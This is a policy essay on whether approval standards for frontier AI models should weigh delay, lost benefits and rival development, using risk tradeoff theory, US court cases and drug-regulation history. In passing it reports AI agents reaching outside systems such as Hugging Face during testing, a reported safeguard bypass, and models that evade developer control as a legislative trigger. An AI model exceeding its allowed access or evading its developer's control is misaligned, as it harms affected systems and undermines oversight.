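# Whether approval of a frontier AI model should count the risks of delay, lost benefits and rival development

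## What an approval standard can count

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, help with scientific research and work through long tasks with little supervision, and some of the same abilities could help a person break into a computer network or make a weapon. One way to govern them is to require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a new one. Whoever grants approval needs an approval standard, a rule for what a developer must show first. The target risk is the danger that the review is meant to reduce, which here is the danger from the model under review.

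Suppose a reviewer tests a model and concludes that, judged in isolation, it is too dangerous to release. The developer answers that hospitals are waiting for the model and that people will die without it. A minister adds that a less careful state is close to building something similar and will take the lead if approval is refused. Both point to countervailing risks, meaning dangers that refusal would create or increase. Neither disputes the reviewer's test findings, so what the reviewer does next depends on which effects the standard allows the reviewer to count.

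### Who reviews frontier models today

Developers do most of the reviewing themselves, against safety policies they wrote. They have begun to work with outside evaluators, but they can limit those evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The United States has a voluntary federal process. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. The White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Six companies have agreed to hire external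 auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). California and the European Union impose binding duties on developers.

The US government has stopped a model despite having a voluntary process. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its systems after a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both systems off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

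No international body approves or refuses frontier models. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it. At the General Assembly in September 2026, more than 30 countries backed a declaration that urged states to explore whether they need a new AI institution, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. The Brussels Times reports in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* that Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked member states for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year.

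### The absolute, marginal and net tests

A reviewer who applies an absolute test approves a model only if the model's own risk is below a fixed ceiling. The usual examples come from aviation and nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation rule that the probability of a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Such a ceiling stays the same even if a foreign airline flies less safe aircraft. Costs can still matter below the ceiling, because many safety rules require operators to bring the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and what is practicable depends partly on the cost of reducing the risk.

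Frontier AI developers mostly set their ceilings on capability instead of harm. If a model can, for example, assist substantially with a cyberattack, the developer must add certain safeguards or hold the model back. Capability is only a proxy for harm, because the amount of harm also depends on who tries to misuse the model and what defences they meet. Ziosi and colleagues therefore find these ceilings hard to tie to concrete accidents.

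Under a marginal test, the reviewer approves a model if it adds little to the risk that other systems already pose. European transport regulation contains a similar principle, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The result depends heavily on the comparison, and AI developers have used several: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's current one. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already on sale, each release can pass as a small addition and then become the baseline for the next. Total risk then climbs even though no single review records a large increase, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Reviewers' findings would be comparable if they all used the same baseline, the world that would exist if they refused approval. But every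 small addition would still pass, so someone would also have to monitor total risk.

A reviewer who applies a net test approves a model if expected harm, across all the effects counted, is lower with approval than without it. General risk management also has a precedent for this, a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Whether benefits count can depend on the reviewer's definition of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide for frontier AI because they consider protecting life the main objective there. They also doubt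 that cost-benefit analysis suits a field with so much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to quantify.

### Delay, forgone benefits and rivals

Someone drafting a net test still has to choose which effects to count. Forgone benefits are gains, including averted harm, that people lose or receive late because the reviewer refuses or postpones approval. Estimating them requires knowing who would have used the model, what they would have used it for, and what they would have used without it.

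Rival risk is how much refusing approval would change the danger from other developers and states. This change can be much smaller than the total danger they pose. If a hostile state would build its own system at the same pace whatever the reviewer decided, that system adds nothing to rival risk, however dangerous it may be. An international body would face a further difficulty because the rival one member fears may be another member.

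The effects of refusing approval depend on how long the refusal lasts, which may be three months or forever. If the model is released later, patients wait longer for its benefits and competitors may catch up, but the developer may also use the time to fix the faults that the reviewer found.

One formula holds these effects together. In words, the net effect of approval on expected harm is the change in the model's own risk, plus the change in risk from rivals, minus the change in harm averted. In symbols:

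ΔH = ΔM + ΔR − ΔB

M is the expected harm done by or through the model under review, R is the expected harm from rivals and their systems, and B is the harm that the model averts. Each Δ is the value under approval minus the value under refusal. If ΔH is negative, approval lowers expected harm, and the model passes a net test that counts everything.

| Test | What the reviewer has to find out | Terms kept |
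|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Whether the model's own risk is below the ceiling | M under approval, with no comparison to refusal |
| Marginal | How much the model adds to the risk from existing systems | ΔM, less any misuse that would otherwise move to those systems |
| Net | Whether approval lowers expected harm | ΔM, and whichever of ΔR and ΔB the standard admits |

The marginal row excludes harm that would happen whether or not the reviewer approved the model. For example, a fraudster might use the approved model but turn to a competitor's product if the reviewer refused it. The fraud adds to M under approval and to R under refusal, so it cancels out of the sum. This cancellation is the only part of the rival term that a marginal test uses. The test leaves out any change in what rivals build or how fast they build it.

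When a refusal would help a careless rival, R is higher under refusal, so ΔR is negative and favours approval. But a release might also show competitors what is possible or push them to hurry, which would make ΔR positive and count against approval. ΔM is usually smaller than the model's full risk, because a developer may keep using a model internally after a reviewer has refused its release. Biometric Update points out that the well-known 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems, including those of the software platform Hugging Face, all happened during testing, before any customer had the models. A reviewer who can refuse training can prevent this internal risk, which remains if the reviewer can only refuse release.

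The formula has no separate term for delay because delay already affects all three differences by changing what "refusal" means. Adding a term for it would count the same losses twice. The formula also excludes benefits that do not avert harm, such as higher incomes or pleasure, unless someone converts them into the same unit.

M and B are also hard to separate because they often come from the same ability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal for graded hazard levels, opens with the observation that models that could help cure deadly diseases could also help someone develop biological weapons. Safeguards that restrict such an ability may therefore reduce both M and B.

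The absolute, marginal and net tests can produce different results for the same model. A system that is good at finding security holes in software may fail an absolute test but pass a marginal one if several equally good systems are already on sale. A model that has great medical value, but also dangerous knowledge of biology found in no other system, would fail both of those tests and might pass a net one. Counting more effects can also work against the developer. A model that is harmless in itself passes the absolute and marginal tests, but it can fail the net test if its release would set off a careless race among competitors.

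### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A reviewer makes a wrongful approval by letting through a model that does net harm, and a wrongful refusal by blocking one that would have done net good. Both definitions use the whole of ΔH, so a reviewer who applies an absolute or a marginal test and measures everything in it correctly can still make either error. Some errors come from terms the drafters left out of the test rather than from bad estimates.

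Wrongful refusals are harder to see than wrongful approvals. When an approved model causes a disaster, investigators can study it, and people know they were hurt. But patients never learn that a refused model would have helped find a treatment for them. Refusal also keeps the model from building up a record of use that might show the decision was wrong. A reviewer who learns only from approved models will hear about wrongful approvals far more often than wrongful refusals, and may become steadily more cautious.

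There are reasons not to make too much of this. An error that is hard to see may also be small. Developers lose revenue when a reviewer turns them down, so they have a motive, as well as the money, to publicise the benefits the public is missing. Some harms from approval are also hard to see. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers test many safeguards on short exchanges, although serious effects, such as those on users' mental health, may build up over months and many conversations.

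A reviewer can reverse a mistaken refusal a month later, although the lost time can't be recovered. A mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) once they have left the developer's control.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the same dilemma for regulation as a whole, where premature rules could obstruct progress and slow ones could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He recommends putting out rough risk-management practices early and revising them often, but concedes that this is much harder for a government than for a company. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic. His advice applies more to writing standards than to single decisions, where a reviewer has to answer yes or no with the evidence at hand.

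That evidence may be too limited to show afterwards which error, if any, occurred. The June suspension of Anthropic's models raised questions about the basis for the restriction and how anyone could review it. An outsider cannot tell whether the government was right without an account of how dangerous the reported bypass was and an estimate of what users lost in 18 days.

### Relevance, competence and place in the procedure

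Arguments about benefits and rivals often conflate three questions: whether a consideration matters morally, whether a technical reviewer is competent to judge it, and whether it belongs in the standard or in a later political decision. A person can consistently hold that lost benefits matter morally, but that technical reviewers are not competent to judge them and that they belong in the political decision.

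There is a strong case that the risks of delay, lost benefits and rival development are morally relevant. A death from a disease that the model would have helped to cure is as bad as a death from a weapon that it helped to build. Some people hold that a regulator bears more responsibility for harm it licenses than for harm it fails to prevent, or that a state may not excuse its own dangerous conduct by pointing to what another state would do. These objections are serious, but they mostly concern how much weight an effect should get and do not show that it is irrelevant.

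Whether reviewers are competent to judge lost benefits and rival development is a harder question. Karnofsky notes that risk assessment for nuclear plants concentrates on a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, and US drug approval rests on studies of predefined indicators of health, including whether the drug works. Drug reviewers therefore count benefits, but they measure them in the same trials that reveal the side effects. Testing an AI model produces no such evidence about a foreign laboratory's schedule or how quickly hospitals would adopt the model. Intelligence agencies and health economists may know something about these matters, but a specialist in biological weapons or software security has no particular advantage in judging them.

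Two replies limit this argument. The first is that reviewers also struggle to judge the model's own risk, so the difference in competence is one of degree. Karnofsky points out that to judge how far a model helps someone make a biological weapon, they would need to know which kinds of actor it helps, with which weapons and by how much, and that there is hardly any relevant history for loss of control over AI systems. The second reply is that leaving a factor out of the sum treats it as zero, which is itself an estimate and sometimes a poor one. Reviewers who cannot judge rival risk therefore have a reason to pass the question to somebody else, but not to assume that the risk is zero.

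Fear of rival states can affect how strong a review is before any model reaches it, as it helped to do with the US executive order on AI. President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21, 2026, but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the withdrawal to worries about American competitiveness. Trump said that day that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's newsletter piece *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on June 2.

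A legislature can also have one body assess the danger and another decide whether to seek a halt. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, under which independent evaluators would report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The trigger is a form of absolute test, met by a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. As described, the bill would not require evaluators to estimate what a rival would do, but Commerce officials could consider it, since they apparently don't have to ask for a halt.

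Another arrangement leaves the finding entirely to the reviewers but lets a political body permit a model that failed their test. It depends on reviewers being able to report unwelcome results. The US government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the connection to bring it prominence and perhaps money. If a reviewer softens a finding because politicians worry about a rival, the risk of rival development affects the decision without anyone having estimated it.

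Published reasons are the obvious safeguard, but the US executive doesn't have to give any. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank concerned mainly with political abuse of this power, says in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the executive can keep a model off the market without set criteria, a threshold or a route of appeal. Published reasons would also matter if a government overrode its reviewers to permit a model for its benefits or to stay ahead of a rival. The decision may be right, but a court or legislature can check it only if it can read both the reviewers' finding and the grounds for setting it aside.

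## Risk-risk tradeoff analysis and its critics

Regulators weighed countervailing risks in medicine, chemicals and road safety long before anyone proposed licensing AI models. The best-known account of how to do this is *Risk versus Risk* (1995), edited by the law professor Jonathan Wiener and John Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In their method, risk tradeoff analysis, a regulator estimates both the harm a safety measure would prevent and the harm it would cause, then compares them.

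The idea comes from medicine, where most treatments have side effects. Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State. It found that 3.7% of hospital stays led to an injury from the care itself, and that 14% of those injuries were fatal. Doctors now mostly accept that they have to manage such harm, but Wiener thinks applying the same idea to regulation still provokes indignation. He considers it almost certain that American risk regulation of the previous three decades had done more good than harm, but argues that it could have done more good.

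### Four types of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The examples in the table come from Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), a law review article critical of the method. The last column gives a possible counterpart for a reviewer who refuses to approve an AI model.

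| Type | Kind of harm | People | Example | Possible result of refusing an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamate sweeteners, over cancer, led consumers to saccharin, which researchers also linked to cancer | Criminals attack the same hospitals with a rival's similar model |
| Substitution | Different | Same | The flame retardant Tris protected children in pyjamas from fire but raised their risk of some cancers | A country avoids cyberattacks but becomes weaker against a hostile army |
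| Transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and their neighbours to lead | The developer moves the release abroad, and foreigners suffer the fraud |
| Transformation | Different | Different | Fuel economy rules cut toxic exhaust but put drivers in smaller, less safe cars | Office workers avoid fraud, while patients wait longer for a treatment |

Rival development can be any of the four types, depending on what the rival builds and whom it threatens. Delay is usually a transformation, because the patients who wait are mostly not the people misuse would have hurt. It becomes an offset if the model would have helped defenders. For example, if banks could have used a refused model to repair their software, their customers stay exposed to the same kind of attack the reviewer wanted to prevent. The types are also harder to tell apart when the target risk is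 a catastrophe that could kill anyone, since the waiting patients are then among the people the refusal protects.

Delay also fits the scheme awkwardly because the harm of refusing a model appears only in comparison with approving it. A patient is no worse off the day after the refusal than the day before. Rascoff and Revesz do count lost protection as a side harm. For example, a water utility that cuts chlorine because of its cancer risk may let back the microbes that the chlorine was killing. But people were already drinking the chlorinated water, whereas nobody yet has the refused model. An analyst who compares refusal with approval will therefore count the delay in full, but one who compares it with the present may see no countervailing risk.

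Rival development raises a deeper problem, because Graham and Wiener classify harms by their type and their victims, not by how the safety measure leads to them. After the cyclamate ban, consumers switched to another sweetener. The US decision to halt logging in much of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl is closer to the AI case. According to *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017), buyers turned to cellulose from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia or Brazilian eucalyptus plantations. Foreign producers made that harm possible, but they were only meeting demand, whereas a rival state can respond to a refusal to approve a model by speeding up, slowing down, stealing the model or offering a treaty.

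A rival's response is more like another player's move than a side effect, and other governments can influence it. The rival also bears some of the responsibility for what it builds. It may also exploit the standard. If a state knows that reviewers approve more models when they fear its programme, it can exaggerate that programme to win approval for a model it hopes to copy.

Some analysts extend the method to lost income. Ralph Keeney estimated that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, in 1980 dollars, might lead to one death, because poorer people tend to die younger. By the same reasoning, refusing to approve an AI model could cause deaths by slowing economic growth. Graham and Wiener exclude these effects from their method because all kinds of spending can lower incomes, not just spending on safety. Rascoff and Revesz add that the causation may run the other way, since illness also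 makes people poor. A reviewer has better grounds for counting a particular treatment that patients would lose than for counting deaths inferred from national income.

### Weighing the risks and looking for a better option

Graham and Wiener give regulators six things to compare: the size of each risk, the number of people exposed, the certainty of the estimates, the kind of harm, its distribution and its timing. They do not say how to weigh one factor against another. A reviewer might have to compare a small, poorly understood chance of a disaster that affects everyone with a likely loss to a few thousand patients next year. The reviewer could use the six factors to see where those risks differ, but would still have to decide how much each difference mattered.

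Certainty is the easiest of the six to mishandle. Safety assessors often make deliberately cautious assumptions that raise their estimates of harm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, hold that a safety action should be judged by its net reduction in risk, and warn that uneven caution can lead a regulator to replace a small risk with a large one. An AI reviewer would make this mistake by assuming the worst case for the model under review but only a mid-range estimate for the rival, and a minister who reversed those assumptions would make the opposite mistake.

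Wiener uses airbags to illustrate a better option. By 1997, US regulators had counted 1,500 people saved and 19 drivers killed by driver-side airbags, and 164 people saved and 32 children killed by passenger-side airbags. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Wiener draws this choice as movement along a curve, where more protection against one risk means less protection against the other. A "smart" airbag that protected both groups better would shift the whole curve outwards, and Wiener calls such an option "risk-superior".

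For an AI model, a comparable option might be to give the maintainers of important software access first, so that they can repair the security holes it finds before attackers can use it. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse cannot choose this option, which is a good reason to allow conditional approvals. But better options may take time to find, just as engineers first had to invent the smart airbag. Wiener also wants regulators to count the cost of the analysis itself, and to stop when further study would cost more than the errors it would prevent.

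### What US courts have required

Federal courts have made American agencies carry out parts of this analysis. The best-known cases concern asbestos, fuel economy and ozone.

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the manufacture and sale of asbestos products, the first time it had used section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban a dangerous substance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). An industry group sued, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule, partly because the EPA had explicitly declined to consider how toxic the likely substitutes were, although some could cause cancer. Wiener cites the case to illustrate another danger, that cars might crash more often without the best material for their brake linings. Rothschild (2024) recounts that the act then had a long reputation as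 a dead letter. A duty to study substitutes can thus stop a regulator altogether when a court enforces it by striking down the rule.

The fuel economy case arose after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided in 1989 not to lower its standard for 1990 model cars, which was 27.5 miles per gallon. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert sued. Mikva's partial dissent in *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* sets out their claim that the agency had underestimated the danger of keeping the standard. They argued that the standard made large cars more expensive, so more people would buy small cars or keep driving old ones, and more would die in crashes.

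The governing statute does not list safety among the factors for setting the standard. But the agency had treated safety as part of technological or economic feasibility, as the same court later noted in *Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. Judge Stephen Williams opened the 1992 majority opinion with "Choice means giving something up."

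The majority found that the agency had not properly addressed the risk to safety and sent the decision back for a genuine explanation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin*. Mikva thought the agency had considered the risk adequately and that the majority was intruding on its work. In 1995 the court found enough support in the record to leave the 27.5-mile standard in place, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1995).

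Of the three cases, this one is the most similar to refusing to approve an AI model. The agency had kept a restriction in force, and the court treated that as a decision that could lead to deaths. Those deaths would also have depended on the choices of carmakers and buyers. But the agency had crash records and sales figures to help it predict those choices, and nobody has a comparable record of how states respond when another country refuses to approve a frontier model.

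The ozone case, *American Trucking v. EPA*, concerned air quality standards the EPA tightened in 1997. Ground-level ozone harms breathing, but it also blocks some ultraviolet light, so industry groups argued that cutting it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant. The agency read this as covering only the effects that make a substance a pollutant, not its benefits. In 1999 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected that reading. Williams found it "bizarre" that a health statute would make an agency look at only half of a substance's health effects. The court told the EPA to determine whether ozone has a beneficial effect and, if so, to count it when assessing ozone's net effect on health.

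The EPA then studied the question and in 2001 proposed to keep the standard, because it judged the lost protection from ultraviolet light negligible compared with the benefits for breathing. Two economists complained that the agency had not given the evidence enough weight. The court upheld the ozone standard in 2002, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Trucking Ass'n v. EPA* (2002).

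The judges in these cases required the agencies to consider a side harm and explain their conclusions, but did not weigh the risks themselves. The fuel economy and ozone standards both survived once the agencies had complied. A similar duty on AI reviewers would not necessarily lead to more approvals, but it would give developers another ground for challenging a refusal. Some statutes forbid agencies to weigh such effects at all.

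Another remedy, suggested by an older case, is to regulate the substitute as well. When the EPA banned the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in the 1970s, Shell argued that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which carried the same cancer risk. The court replied that no law requires a regulator to address every hazard at once. The EPA could deal with heptachlor later because it had authority over that pesticide too. A national AI reviewer has no authority over a foreign laboratory, but an international body might if the rival state were a member. It could then respond to the risk of rival development by reviewing the rival's model instead of approving the model already under review.

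### Whether precaution can guide the choice

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that governments that want to avoid this weighing cannot simply take the precautionary course, because the precautionary principle in its strong form does not identify one. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But regulation and inaction also create potential risks, so the principle forbids stringent regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein argues that people who think it gives them an answer have usually considered only some of the risks.

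By this argument, the principle forbids both approving an AI model, which might lead to a disaster, and refusing it, which might leave patients without a cure or let a reckless state get ahead. It also forbids a short postponement, which carries a little of each danger.

Sunstein criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he distinguishes it from the weak form, which applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. Philosophers have defended versions between the two. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would have decision-makers avoid the worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the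 Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle strict enough to demand a precaution must not also rule it out.

These narrower principles can avoid the paralysis when only one option threatens a catastrophe. If a model might cause a disaster from which society could not recover, and refusal would only postpone some useful products, they favour refusal. Lost medical benefits are harder to handle, because a death from delayed treatment is irreversible for the person who dies, and few people would say they care little about it. Rival development is harder still, because if a rival's system might cause the same catastrophe, approval and refusal both risk it, and the reviewer must again estimate which makes it more likely.

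### The side benefits of regulation

Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulators should consider side effects, but object that analysts look only for the bad ones. Safety measures can also reduce risks they were not aimed at. American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but accidental deaths from the gas also fell by half during roughly the years when the limits took effect. Given population growth and extra cars, researchers would otherwise have expected twice as many. In another study they cite, a carbon tax of $25 a ton brought reductions in ordinary air pollution worth about $13 to $14 for each ton of carbon avoided, or roughly half the tax.

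They trace the bias to the method's history. Risk tradeoff analysis gained support among opponents of regulation after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and again after the Republican victories in Congress in 1994. Wiener denies that only one party worries about side effects, and points out that liberals worry about those of dams, police chases and long prison sentences. But his stated goal supports the objection. He wants regulators to maximise the difference between the target risk they reduce and the countervailing risk they create, which leaves out other risks that regulation incidentally reduces.

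Graham and Wiener had anticipated this point. They wrote that "coincident risk reductions", or accidental benefits, occur but are probably rarer than countervailing risks, because organised groups press regulators to move a risk away from them and the people who receive it often have no voice in the decision. They argued that no similar pressure produces accidental benefits, and that officials who noticed one might reduce it or ask for political support in return.

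Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only transfers and transformations, in which the new harm falls on different people. Groups want to lower their own risk and have no reason to prefer a measure that hurts others. They may prefer one with side benefits, because it brings them allies. Officials also gain little from removing a side benefit, and often can't. For example, a rule that moves power stations from coal to gas to cut sulphur dioxide will also cut carbon dioxide.

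The reply is convincing, but it does not show that side benefits are as common as side harms. Rascoff and Revesz give examples rather than a count, and their opponents have no count either. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), wrote that no one knew how often safety measures shift risk, and that many or most did their job without a conspicuous shift. The objection is stronger on who brings side effects to the regulator's attention. Companies that oppose a rule have a strong incentive to search for its side harms and raise them in court, while the people who would gain from its side benefits may not know about them. A developer whose model fails review has the same incentive to search for harms caused by that decision.

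### The symmetry rule

Rascoff and Revesz propose a "mirror image principle" that treats side benefits the same way as side harms. Under an approval standard based on this principle, reviewers who count a harm that refusal would cause must also count any harm that refusal would prevent, if it is equally remote and equally well supported by evidence. The same rule applies to the side effects of approval.

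Rascoff and Revesz describe a regulator deciding which of a measure's effects to count. Counting only the nearest effects gives an incomplete picture but does not favour either side. The analysis becomes biased when the regulator includes more remote harms but not more remote benefits. An AI reviewer would do this by counting the chance that refusing approval helps a rival catch up, but not the chance that it slows the rival down. Refusal can slow a rival that would have copied the released model or hurried to match it.

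Counting one more effect of refusal can reverse the result of a net test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose approval would add 80 units of expected harm from the model itself, while refusal would add 50 units from rivals who catch up and lose benefits worth 40. Approval then leads to 10 fewer units of expected harm than refusal would, and the model passes. If refusal would also deprive rivals of a model to copy, preventing 15 units of harm, the net rival risk falls from 50 to 35. Approval then leads to 5 more units of expected harm than refusal would, and the model fails.

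Time for safety research is counted in the same way. If a refusal gives researchers six months to find a safeguard that every developer then adopts, the harm the safeguard prevents should be weighed against the harm of six months' delay. Wiener's rule that only the incremental change counts applies here too, so the benefits of refusal exclude research that would have happened anyway and time the developer spends making the model more capable. A reviewer who demands evidence that a rival would use the delay should also demand evidence that safety researchers would use it.

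The rule also constrains people who favour refusal. A government that counts slowing some rivals as a benefit of refusal has to accept evidence that refusal would speed up others, and one that counts speculative safety research cannot dismiss lost medical benefits as speculative. The rule doesn't settle how many effects to consider, because a standard can be symmetrical whether it ignores rivals altogether or counts everything they might do.

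## Harm from refusing or delaying approval

Suppose a reviewer refuses to approve an AI model that would have led to a new cancer drug, and a patient later dies of the cancer. Whether the refusal harmed her depends on what harm is measured against. The refusal left her no worse off than she was before, but worse off than she would have been if the reviewer had approved the model.

A net test compares refusal or delay with approval, but that comparison is very broad as a definition of harm. By that definition, a stranger who keeps his savings harms everyone he could have helped with them, though few people think he has wronged them all. Anyone who uses the definition also needs a rule for deciding which harms a person is responsible for.

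A drafter can avoid the word "harm" by writing a standard that refers to deaths or illness. The patient's death is equally bad for her under either definition of harm. The real dispute is over whether a reviewer should give her death the same weight as one that an approved model causes.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing a man into a river is worse than failing to pull him out, even if he drowns either way. As an objection to giving forgone benefits full weight, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

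1. Doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing the same amount of harm.
2. A reviewer who approves a model that kills people does harm.
3. A reviewer who refuses a model that would have saved people only allows harm, because it is the disease that kills them.
4. The distinction applies to governments as it does to individuals.
5. Therefore a reviewer should give lost benefits less weight than harm from the model.

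Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion only discounts lost benefits and does not exclude them.

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, attack the fourth premise. They assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters about 18 murders, a figure from one study whose methods other researchers dispute. They ask why a state should be held responsible for the deaths of people it executes but not for those of murder victims it could have saved. A defender of the distinction can reply that the state intends the deaths of the people it executes but not those of murder victims, and that a murderer's act comes between the state's choice of penalty and the victim's death.

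Sunstein and Vermeule reply that governments, unlike individuals, always have to choose some policy for regulating other people, and permitting something is one such choice. They doubt that the distinction between acts and omissions makes sense for governments. Even if it does, they argue, it does not settle who is to blame, because a government can be culpable for failing to do what it is obliged to do. People would still blame a government that ignored domestic violence, for example, even though it only failed to act.

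They also point out that most modern deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they have good results, make an exception when enough lives are at stake. Only someone who keeps the distinction for governments and rejects that exception can treat lives lost through inaction as irrelevant.

Critics answer that an execution is a distinct kind of wrong because the state kills on purpose. *Killing in Good Conscience* adds that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state if they were expected to prevent worse ones. These are strong objections to executions, but they have much less force against approving a product. A reviewer who approves a model does not intend anyone's death. If a terrorist uses the model to build a weapon, the approval leads to deaths only through the terrorist's choice, just as a state's failure to deter a murder leads to a death only through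 the murderer's choice.

The third premise is doubtful too. Refusing a model is more than standing by, because the state forbids a willing developer to supply it and willing hospitals to use it. That is closer to holding back a swimmer who is about to attempt a rescue, which many people would call doing harm.

Still, the state may be right to stop a rescuer whose method endangers bystanders. A patient who takes a risky drug accepts the danger for her own benefit, but the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk from the model that made it easier, and they may gain nothing from the model. This difference in consent and in who bears the risk is a better reason to give harm from the model extra weight than the distinction between acts and omissions. The reviewer must still decide how much extra weight to give.

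### What the 1962 drug amendments cost

Medicine has the longest record of regulators keeping useful products from the people who need them. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency raised no objection in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

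In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from the 1962 amendments to US drug law. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier pattern to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them.

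Peltzman then valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. To estimate how much patients had wasted on useless drugs before 1962, he used experts' ratings of the drugs and looked at how demand for new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If companies had been fooling doctors, demand should have fallen once the doctors found out. He concluded that the benefits lost greatly exceeded the waste avoided, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

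Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death. It also reported his findings that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of ineffective ones. The economist Milton Friedman publicised the study in Newsweek, but a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for this kind of research among policy specialists.

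Economists also disputed the study, beginning with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the journal that had published it. Companies might have introduced fewer drugs even without the amendments, because they had already made the easier discoveries and because thalidomide had made everyone more careful. A later comparison used Britain, where regulation was lighter, as a control. Research productivity fell in both countries, but it fell more in the United States, which suggests that the amendments caused only part of the decline.

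The study's valuation is also open to question, because consumer surplus measures a drug's worth by the demand for it, and Congress had acted because it thought doctors could not tell which drugs worked. If doctors keep prescribing a useless drug for years, this method counts that as a benefit. The study is therefore good evidence that requiring more proof can harm patients more than it helps them, but weaker evidence of the size of the net harm.

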